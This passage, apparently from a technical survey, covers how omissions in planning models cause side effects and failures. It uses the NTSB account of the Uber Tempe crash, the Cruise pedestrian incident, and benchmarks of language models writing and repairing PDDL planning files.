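A person who can't easily change the robot's model may be able to change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The robot plans its route and shows the person some sample journeys. The person estimates the damage and picks the modification ω with the greatest value:

penalty before − penalty after − cost of ω.

The robot then plans again for the modified room. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or the damage is no smaller, the person reverses the change and tries another.

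In the experiments, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square of rug, and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. For the two squares on the direct route, the sheet is worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 and removal 10 − 0.8 = 9.2. Neither changes the robot's plan, because the robot's state doesn't include the rug. Leaving out the rug made the plan harmful, but it also lets the robot keep its fast route after either change.

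In the box-pushing tests, the person could choose from 24 modifications to the room and avoided all side effects after seeing at most five sample journeys. The robot's state contained only its position and whether it was pushing the box, and it was allowed no slack. Learning from feedback failed under these conditions. Shaping the room also worked when no policy could have avoided the damage in the original room.

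The results were more mixed in a driving simulation, where going fast over potholes gave passengers a rough ride or damaged the car. The person could fill potholes or lower the speed limit. Trying every option eliminated the damage after ten sample journeys, but trying at most four only reduced it.

Shaping moves the difficulty from the robot to the person, who has to notice the damage, predict the robot's route and have control over the surroundings. In the simulations, a program stood in for the person and used a ready-made list of modifications. The method also doesn't account for the possibility that a change that suits one task may hinder another task or another robot.

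### Asking which features may change

Sometimes the robot can predict that it will dirty the carpet but doesn't know whether the owner minds. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the state into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it has no instructions about. To be safe, the robot treats changing any feature in the last group as forbidden until the owner gives permission.

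Asking about everything would burden the owner, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. In the example, it has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a carpet. The robot computes the best plan if everything is allowed, and only the carpet is relevant to that plan. It then forbids changing the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so both become relevant. Repeating this adds only a second box. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan would change them, whatever the owner answers. The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and the robot can skip 11 of them.

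If the robot may ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most by which a different question could have led to a better result. Suppose the safe route takes 12 pushes, a route over the rug takes 8, and a route that involves opening a closed door takes 10. The robot may ask about the rug or the door, but not both.

| Question | Worst case | Cost after asking | Cost after the other question | Regret |
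|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the rug? | Only opening the door is allowed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| May I open the door? | Only dirtying the rug is allowed | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The robot asks about the rug. The rule for choosing its question needs no probabilities for the owner's answers, but it may favour a question that the owner will almost certainly answer no to.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and is only looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop this assumption in a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

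Both methods assume that the robot has a complete model of the world and lacks only information about the owner's wishes. A missing variable is a more serious omission. If the state has no variable for the carpet, the robot treats the quickest route as harmless and has no reason to ask.

### Leaving other agents' goals within reach

A planner can avoid some side effects without asking anyone, by assuming that damage usually consists in preventing others from doing what they want. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply this idea to classical planning. They compare three quantities that a planner could minimise:

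- the number of facts that the plan changes without the goal requiring it;
- the number of goals that other agents could have reached before the plan but can't reach afterwards;
- the number of other agents' existing plans that no longer work.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The truck can clean at most three squares on the way.

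The method counts blocked goals by extending the planning problem. After the truck reaches the factory, the planner takes each of the animals' goals in turn, always starting from the state the truck left behind. It can either find a plan for the animal, with no penalty, or give up on that goal and incur a penalty. The plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore one in which the truck blocks as few goals as possible. An ordinary planner that supports action costs can solve the extended problem.

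| What the planner minimises | Facts changed | Animal goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the truck's own goal | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Animal goals blocked | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |

Changing fewer facts didn't help the animals. In another test problem it made matters worse, because the plan that changed two facts instead of six blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The number of changes is a poor measure of harm because a moved chair and a broken vase each count as one change.

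Minimising blocked goals worked better. In five of the 12 test problems, the ordinary planner blocked at least one goal, though three of these were a single problem and two copies of it with irrelevant objects added. Across all 12, the goal-preserving plans blocked only one goal, the one in the table. Planning took 14 to 97 seconds instead of about half a second, and preparing the extended problem took up to 50 seconds more. The tests assumed that the others act only after the robot has finished.

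This method would protect the rug only if somebody on the list had a goal that required it to be clean. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the state must also be able to represent the damage, such as whether a vase is broken. They suggest that classical planning has overlooked side effects partly because people write its models by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to describe the harm. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, slides for a 2022 workshop, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that models learned from data may have much larger vocabularies. A planner could then detect more side effects before acting, but the three researchers also expect that people using such models may be more likely to leave something out of the goal.

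## The pedestrian whose path Uber's test car could not predict

The rugs and animals in those tests were simulated, but on 18 March 2018 gaps in a model of the road contributed to a real death. Shortly before ten that night, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

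Uber's system planned the car's motion from a description of the surrounding objects and a model of what each would do next. An omission in either could therefore have the same effects as in the earlier cases, even though the system was not a PDDL planner.

### Classes, goals and tracking history

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system assigned each object it detected to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

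The system assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's tracking history.

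If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car normally adjusted its speed or steering. Uber had separate rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required one of the following:

- a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (0.71 g);
- a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. If the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

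### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | The car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
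| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

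The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed from 45 to 39 mph, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The woman's actual path was simple. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her, and at the edge of the left through lane 1.7 seconds later. The road's dimensions suggest that she walked roughly 10 feet in that time. At the same pace, she would have crossed the left lane in another 2.3 seconds and entered the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the impact, which is close to the system's record of her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. A straight line through her first two positions would therefore have predicted the conflict almost four seconds before the impact, although the car's own measurements may have been noisier than the positions used here.

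Those seconds would have given the car enough room to stop. Within Uber's braking limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 140 feet. The test car was 243 feet from the pedestrian when she entered the left lane, but only a little over 70 feet away when the system detected the emergency.

### Where the model was at fault

The most damaging omission from the system's state was probably the pedestrian's tracking history. After each change of class, the system described a woman walking across the road in the same way as a stationary object in the same place. The state had lost the Markov property, as the blocks model did without "in gripper". The sensors had recorded her earlier positions, but the system no longer used them to predict her path. It recovered some history whenever a class lasted for more than a moment, but by then it had also assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle, and it predicted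 that she would travel along the lane.

Making predicted paths depend on an object's class was a fault in the action model for other road users. Expecting a bicycle to follow its lane isn't unreasonable, but assuming that unknown objects stay put is harder to defend. That assumption is much like the STRIPS assumption. Goldman and colleagues' planner for the robot arm used the opposite rule and guarded against every event it couldn't rule out. A car can't follow that rule strictly, since it would have to stop for every unidentified object beside the road, but classifying an object as "unknown" is weak evidence that it will not move.

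Uber's software designers started from a list of goals a pedestrian might have, which didn't include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they regularly met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

This assumption may explain less of the crash than it seems to. The NTSB attributes the system's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage, and to the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. If recognition was the problem, a new goal for pedestrians would not have helped by itself, because the system could have assigned her that goal only after classifying her as a pedestrian. Keeping her history could have helped however the system classified her.

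Uber's rules also restricted the car's own actions. The state did not include the hazard until 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then the rules stopped the car from braking immediately. The company had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads riskier.

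The delay probably made a fairly small difference to the speed of the impact. By a rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its existing limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because building up the braking force would have taken most of the remaining time. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

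The delay also made sense only if the operator was watching the road, yet none of the rules that the NTSB describes made it depend on where she was looking. A camera was filming her face, but for later review, and the system did not alert her when the delay began.

### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash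 or made it less severe.

The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement.

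Uber had also switched off Volvo's own system, which could warn of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians, whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

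Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product. However, a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gave the simulation's results some independent support. The test used the same model of car at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The modelling choices explain why a system that tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds did nothing about her until the last 1.5 seconds. They don't explain why the operator was looking at her phone, why she was alone in the car or why nobody had noticed her habits. They also don't fully explain the changing classifications, since mistaking a person for a vehicle is an error of perception, and a planner can receive wrong information even if its model omits nothing. The NTSB treated such errors as inevitable during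 development and asked what other protection was in place when they occurred.

### Uber's repairs

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Object whose class changes | Earlier positions discarded | Earlier positions kept |
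| Braking in an emergency | Held back for one second | No delay |
| Collision that braking can't prevent | Alert and gradual slowdown | Emergency braking to reduce the impact |
| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking | Off | On |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Highest test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

To keep Volvo's system on, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime if the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera, which also alerts a supervisor, measures the attention that Uber's original design had assumed, but the NTSB doesn't describe any connection between the camera and the braking rules.

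Uber tested the repairs by running a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than four seconds before that time. Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

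That result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied. The new version also contained other changes, so the improvement could have come from better recognition rather than from keeping the tracking history. Since the software now classified the woman correctly from the start, the test provides little evidence of how it would handle someone it kept misclassifying, which was the problem in Tempe. A more informative test would have made the new software change her classification as the old version had, then checked whether it still predicted her path.

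Removing the one-second delay could have brought back the false alarms that the delay was meant to prevent. Uber told investigators that it had seen no increase in false alarms, but it was driving its cars at no more than 25 mph, and the crash happened on a road where they had been allowed to go 45 mph.

Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division. The NTSB had recommended that the division finish introducing a formal system for managing safety risks, and it closed this recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page.

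### A pedestrian beneath a Cruise car

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made a different mistake about a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis together with a law firm's review of Cruise's dealings with regulators, but removed much of the technical detail as confidential. Less of the evidence is therefore public than in the Tempe case, and no public agency produced it.

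Unlike Uber's system, Cruise's had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. It had checked whether her path or the Nissan's would conflict with its own, but had not considered that the Nissan might hit her. Exponent counted this as a contributing factor, but doubted that anticipating the first collision would have prevented the second. She landed in the Cruise car's lane only 0.78 seconds before it reached her, the last moment at which braking could have avoided contact. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

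The more serious modelling errors came after the impact. The car's estimate of the woman's position was inaccurate, so the system classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to respond to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system didn't register the location as a place to stop.

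The car therefore pulled over because Cruise's model had the wrong values for variables describing the collision and the road. After the impact, the model's state did not represent the woman at all. The sensors briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but the system neither classified nor tracked her. Her changing classification just before the impact made no difference, because the system responded the same way after a collision with anything that wasn't a vehicle.

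The car reached 7.7 mph during the pullover. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the system detected that the left rear wheel was out of step with the others. It treated this as a fault in the car and immediately began to stop, coming to rest three seconds later. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

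In November 2023, Cruise filed a voluntary recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety. Cruise says it updated the software to address the underlying issues. Its announcement doesn't describe the changes or report any tests of them, so it gives outsiders even less information for judging the update than Uber's simulation did for Uber's.

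## Missing facts in planning models written by language models

Engineers wrote the models of the road in the Uber and Cruise cars. A language model can now turn a description in words into a PDDL domain file and problem file within minutes, and an ordinary planner then searches for a plan. This division of labour makes sense because a planner applies its action models exactly, even over hundreds of steps, which is still difficult for language models. But the planner guarantees only that the plan works in the model defined by the files, so if the language model has left out a precondition, the plan may be spurious.

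### A washing machine with its door open

Suppose a user writes: "My shirt is in the basket and the washing machine's door is open. The machine runs only with its door shut. Fabric softener is optional. Wash the shirt." A language model might produce these files:

```
(define (domain laundry)
  (:predicates (in-basket ?x) (inside ?x) (clean ?x)
               (door-shut) (softener-in))

  (:action load
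    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (and (in-basket ?x) (not (door-shut)))
    :effect (and (inside ?x) (not (in-basket ?x))))

  (:action open-door
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (door-shut)
    :effect (not (door-shut)))

  (:action shut-door
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (not (door-shut))
    :effect (door-shut))

  (:action add-softener
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (not (softener-in))
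    :effect (softener-in))

  (:action wash
    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (inside ?x)
    :effect (clean ?x)))

(define (problem one-shirt)
  (:domain laundry)
  (:objects shirt)
  (:init (in-basket shirt))
  (:goal (clean shirt)))
```

The files are syntactically valid, meaning a parser can read them. They are also solvable, since the planner finds a two-step plan to load the shirt and wash it. But they don't match the description, because `wash` lacks the precondition `(door-shut)`. When somebody carries out the plan, the machine doesn't start.

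The files can also match the user's description and still produce a plan that fails. If the user had not mentioned that the washing machine's door must be shut, the plan would fail unless the language model added that condition from its general knowledge of washing machines.

### From valid files to correct ones

Zuo and colleagues released the Planetarium benchmark in 2024 to test whether a problem file written by a language model has the same meaning as a reference file. The model receives the domain file and writes only the objects, initial state and goal. Planetarium turns each problem file into a graph of objects and facts, adds goal facts that the file leaves implicit, and checks whether the two graphs are equivalent, ignoring object names. The benchmark covers only three domains.

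Early results for such translations were poor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for language-model agents, cites a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct.

Newer models do much better on simple problems. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a problem file from a domain file and a description, allowing up to three attempts. Their program accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, had a valid plan and passed review by a language model critic. They then compared the files with references that the program had not used. Each test set had 60 problems, and the prompts for these results contained no worked example.

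| Test set and measure | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium: accepted | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Planetarium: same meaning as the reference | 26.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Planetarium: same facts as the reference | 20.0% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Depots, logistics and satellites: accepted | 41.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Depots, logistics and satellites: same facts | 56.7% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
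| Problems with time or numbers: accepted | 50.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Problems with time or numbers: same facts | 0% | 6.7% | 25.0% |

The gap between the standards is clearest for GPT-4.1 mini. On Planetarium, all of its files parsed and 65% had a plan, but only 26.7% had the right meaning. The gap almost disappeared with GPT-5.5, although about four of its 59 accepted files still described the wrong problem.

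The low figures for matching facts are harder to interpret because a mismatch may be harmless. For instance, a file may spell out a goal fact that the reference leaves implicit. All of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files had the right meaning, yet almost a quarter didn't match the reference fact for fact. When the prompt included one worked example from the same domain, GPT-5.5's matches on depots, logistics and satellites rose from 66.7% to 98.3%, so many of the earlier mismatches were probably differences in convention. On problems with time or numbers, its matches rose only to 13.3%, and Rosa and colleagues also found real omissions there, such as missing starting quantities and files that didn't specify what the planner should minimise.

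These tests are also easier than the task is in practice. Much of their wording closely follows the reference files, and some of it comes from templates that state each fact. A model can therefore score well by transcribing the facts it is given, even if it cannot supply missing ones.

### Rings that a robot pulls out from underneath

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The system receives a description and the names of the actions, and has to write both files, including every predicate, precondition and effect. The language model can edit the files, check their syntax, run the planner and ask a second language model to criticise the plan. It chooses which tool to use next. A simulator with its own hidden action models tests the final plan by running it step by step.

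The test set had 106 problems from four domains. All the methods below used the model DeepSeek v4 Flash. NL2Plan and VML_PDDL are earlier methods that Laule and colleagues adapted for the comparison.

| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
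| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Language model plans directly, reasoning step by step | – | – | 27 | 79 |

PDDLCoder's success rate was 89.6%. Each method ran only once per problem, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Another language model translated each plan into the simulator's action names and made mistakes on about 2% of correct plans, so a few of the failures may come from this translation.

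With PDDLCoder, failed plans were more common than unsolvable files, and the Ring and Peg domain shows why. A robot arm has to move coloured rings to pegs of the same colour, but the description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring that lies under another. In the published example, the red ring starts on the pink peg and the blue ring on the red peg. Moving the red ring first puts it on top of the blue one. A file without the stacking rule lets the arm pull the blue ring out from underneath, so the planner treats this order as valid.

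The critic catches many of these mistakes. It receives only the description, the action names and the plan, because Laule and colleagues wanted it to judge whether the actions made sense, not how the PDDL looked. The system solved 93.3% of the Ring and Peg problems with the critic and 40% without it. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, its success rate was lower with the critic (75%) than without it (85%).

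### Initial states that cannot exist

A language model can also omit a fact from the initial state. A PDDL domain lists the predicates and actions but, as Alexander Shleyfman and Erez Karpas have pointed out, doesn't specify which initial states are possible. With one shirt, the laundry domain has five possible facts and therefore allows 2⁵ = 32 initial states. In eight of them the shirt is both in the basket and in the machine, and in another eight it is in neither.

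The consequences depend on how the actions use the missing fact. If the file omits `(in-basket shirt)`, the planner can't load the shirt and reports that no plan exists, as it did when the coffee shop's entry was missing. If the door starts shut but the file omits `(door-shut)`, the planner treats the door as open under the closed-world assumption. Because `load` requires `(door-shut)` to be false, the planner then returns a plan that loads the shirt through the shut door, and it gives no error message.

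Rosa and colleagues accepted none of the files GPT-4.1 mini wrote for Planetarium's gripper problems, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Most of the critic's objections concerned the facts for where the balls were, which ones the robot was carrying and which grippers were free. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the acceptance rate to 50%.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner's error messages to restore missing facts. In its example, the file for a delivery problem correctly lists the package, the truck and the destination but omits the connection between two locations. The planner finds no plan, the program turns the planner's output into a hint about the missing connection, and the language model adds that fact.

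This planner feedback helped only slightly once the model had been trained for the task. On 1,000 test problems from 13 domains, 9.7% of the readable files from Llama 3.1 8B were solvable at first. Training on examples raised this to 80.1%, and up to five rounds of feedback then raised it to 80.7%.

Planner feedback is also biased towards solvable models. If the user describes an impossible delivery, a program that keeps requesting changes until a plan exists encourages the language model to invent a road. The test by Jiang and colleagues can't reveal this bias because they kept only solvable problems in their benchmark. Repair can also damage a correct file. On the depots, logistics and satellite problems, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% during repair.

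### What each check can detect

The washing machine's missing precondition shows how much the available checks differ.

| Check | Does it detect the missing door condition? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | No | Accepts any well-formed file |
| Planner | No | Reports a problem only when it finds no plan |
| Plan validator, using the same file | No | Uses the same faulty action models |
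| Plan validator, using a correct reference | Yes, at the second step | Somebody has to write the reference |
| Language model as critic | Perhaps | Can miss errors and report false ones |
| Test plans | Yes, if one tries to wash with the door open | Cover only the behaviour they try |

VAL, the standard plan validator, takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan. It applies the actions one by one, checking the preconditions of each action and then the goal at the end. These checks are useful when the plan comes from a person or a language model, but they add little when it comes from a planner that worked from the same files, because a correct planner has already made them. In every run that Rosa and colleagues report, VAL accepted a plan for exactly the same share of problems as the planner had solved. VAL can find the missing door condition only by testing the plan against a different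 model that contains it.

A reference model has gaps too. If the person who wrote it forgot the water tap, comparing it with a generated file that also lacks the tap won't reveal the omission. A new problem usually has no reference model, since anyone who had one wouldn't need a language model to write the file.

A critic needs no reference, but its judgement is uncertain. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's decisions by hand and agreed with only 13. The critic rejected eight of the 17 files that faithfully represented the description and accepted three of the seven that did not. Rosa and colleagues regard it as a source of feedback for repairs, not as a reliable test of faithfulness. Laule and colleagues' critic seems to have been more useful, perhaps because it had the narrower task of finding a physically impossible step in a plan, which may be easier than finding a fact missing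 from a file.

### Repairing a model with test plans

Test plans can detect an omission and guide its repair. Lin, Grastien and Bercher introduced a method for this in 2023 and extended it with Shome in 2025. The user supplies good plans, which must work, and bad plans, each marked with the step that must be the first to fail. The program then looks for the smallest set of edits to the model that makes every test come out right. Each edit adds or removes one precondition or effect of one action.

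For the laundry domain, suppose the user supplies these tests:

- good: load the shirt, add softener, shut the door, wash;
- bad: load the shirt, wash, with the failure at step 2.

The good plan works, but so does the bad one, so the program lists edits that would make the bad plan fail at step 2. One such edit gives `wash` a precondition that is false at that point. The four candidates are that the shirt is in the basket, the shirt is clean, the softener is in, and the door is shut. Requiring the shirt to be clean or in the basket would make the good plan fail too, so the program rules out both of those preconditions.

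Two single-edit repairs remain, one requiring a shut door and the other requiring softener. Both pass all the tests, and the method chooses arbitrarily between repairs of the same size. The user can rule out the softener repair by adding another bad plan, which loads the shirt, adds softener, and then fails at step 3, the wash. Because this plan includes softener, only the door condition explains the failure.

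A person would have seen the answer at once from the predicate names. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested whether language models can also use such names. They took 12 standard planning domains in which an earlier study had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. They gave the language model either the damaged domain alone or the damaged domain with the test plans.

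They measured two things. The first, called F₁, is the agreement between the proposed edits and the true corrections:

precision = correct edits proposed / all edits proposed,

recall = correct edits proposed / all true corrections,

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The second is the share of test plans that behave as they should after the repair. The results below use the models' high-effort reasoning settings.

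| Method | F₁ | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of edits, no language model | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| GLM 5.2, with test plans | 0.82 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without test plans | 0.69 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The method without a language model passes every test by design, but it found only 41% of the true corrections. The softener repair, for example, passes both of the original tests but has an F₁ of 0. The language models found many more of the true corrections but couldn't guarantee that the tests would pass. On Thoughtful, a domain based on a solitaire card game, GLM 5.2 without test plans and DeepSeek V4 Pro with test plans each passed only 6% of the tests. A single wrong edit to a common action may invalidate most of the plans.

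Adding the test plans improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on both measures but lowered GLM 5.2's F₁. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning over many long plans is difficult and can exceed the amount of text a model can handle. They also warn that the models may have seen these public domains during training, so their scores on private ones could be lower. They propose letting a language model rank the possible edits while a conventional solver ensures all the tests pass, but they haven't built this yet. In the laundry example, this combination would choose the door even without the third test.

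Neither approach can add a predicate. Suppose the machine also needs an open water tap, which isn't in the files. The same plan may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday, when somebody has turned off the tap. If the user supplies it as a good plan for Monday and a bad plan for Tuesday, no set of edits satisfies both tests, because the two days are identical in the model. The contradiction shows that a variable is missing, but not which one. Silver and colleagues' program for robots could invent predicates, but only from features that its simulator already recorded.

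### Planning while a precondition is uncertain

A user who suspects a gap may not have any test plans. In 2017, Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati described a way to plan without repairing the model first. The user marks preconditions and effects that an action might have. Each way of deciding which of them are real gives a complete model, so *k* marks give 2ᵏ models. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal:

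R(π) = Σ P(M), summed over all models M in which plan π works.

Suppose the user marks both `(door-shut)` and `(softener-in)` as possible preconditions of `wash`, with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. This gives four possible models.

| Plan | Models in which it works | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Load, wash | 1 of 4 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Load, add softener, wash | 2 of 4 | 0.1 |
| Load, shut the door, wash | 2 of 4 | 0.9 |
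| Load, add softener, shut the door, wash | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The planner can satisfy both doubtful conditions by adding two steps, or accept a 10% risk and save the softener. Two extra steps are a small burden in the laundry example, but elsewhere the conditions may be hard to satisfy or may contradict each other. The number of models also grows quickly, and 20 marks give more than a million. The marks help only with doubts that somebody has stated. A language model could propose these doubts, but a plan that is robust against all of them can still fail because of the tap, which nobody listed.

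### Language models that choose what to leave out

The omissions described so far were mistakes, but researchers have also asked language models to simplify a planning model on purpose. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed PDDL model and a sentence describing the purpose of the simplification. They wrote 35 new examples and ran each one five times. Experts scored how many of the necessary changes GPT-4o made correctly.

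| Kind of simplification | Example | Necessary changes made correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a detail | Ignore a hotel room's view | 97% to 100% |
| Merge alternative actions | "Book hotel" and "book Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 87% to 100% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | Entering a username and a password becomes "log in" | 48% to 100% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Teaching in a hall or online becomes "deliver workshop" | 44% to 70% |

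The second row gives the results for prompts with a worked example. GPT-4o usually merged the actions correctly but had more trouble with the predicates they required. When it merged alternative sequences, it often used "or" in preconditions, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. VAL flagged 49 syntax errors in this group, while the planner flagged 12.

Some errors removed a distinction that the abstraction was meant to keep. In a model of a software project, GPT-4o was supposed to merge two kinds of bug fixing without changing the action for drawing a screen layout. In several runs, it turned that action into a general "task" as well. Such a file can still be valid, and the experts noticed the mistake only because they had a sample solution to compare it with. Banihashemi and colleagues didn't formally verify that the simplified models were sound in the sense of their earlier theory,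 so a plan in one of them may have no counterpart in the detailed model.

Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, added automatic checks. Their aim is a single abstract plan that solves every problem of a certain type, however many objects it has. For a robot that carries balls, a good abstraction counts the balls still to deliver and records whether the robot is holding one, without naming any of them. The language model chooses these features and writes the abstract actions. A program then checks four things in order:

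1. The abstract problem has a solution.
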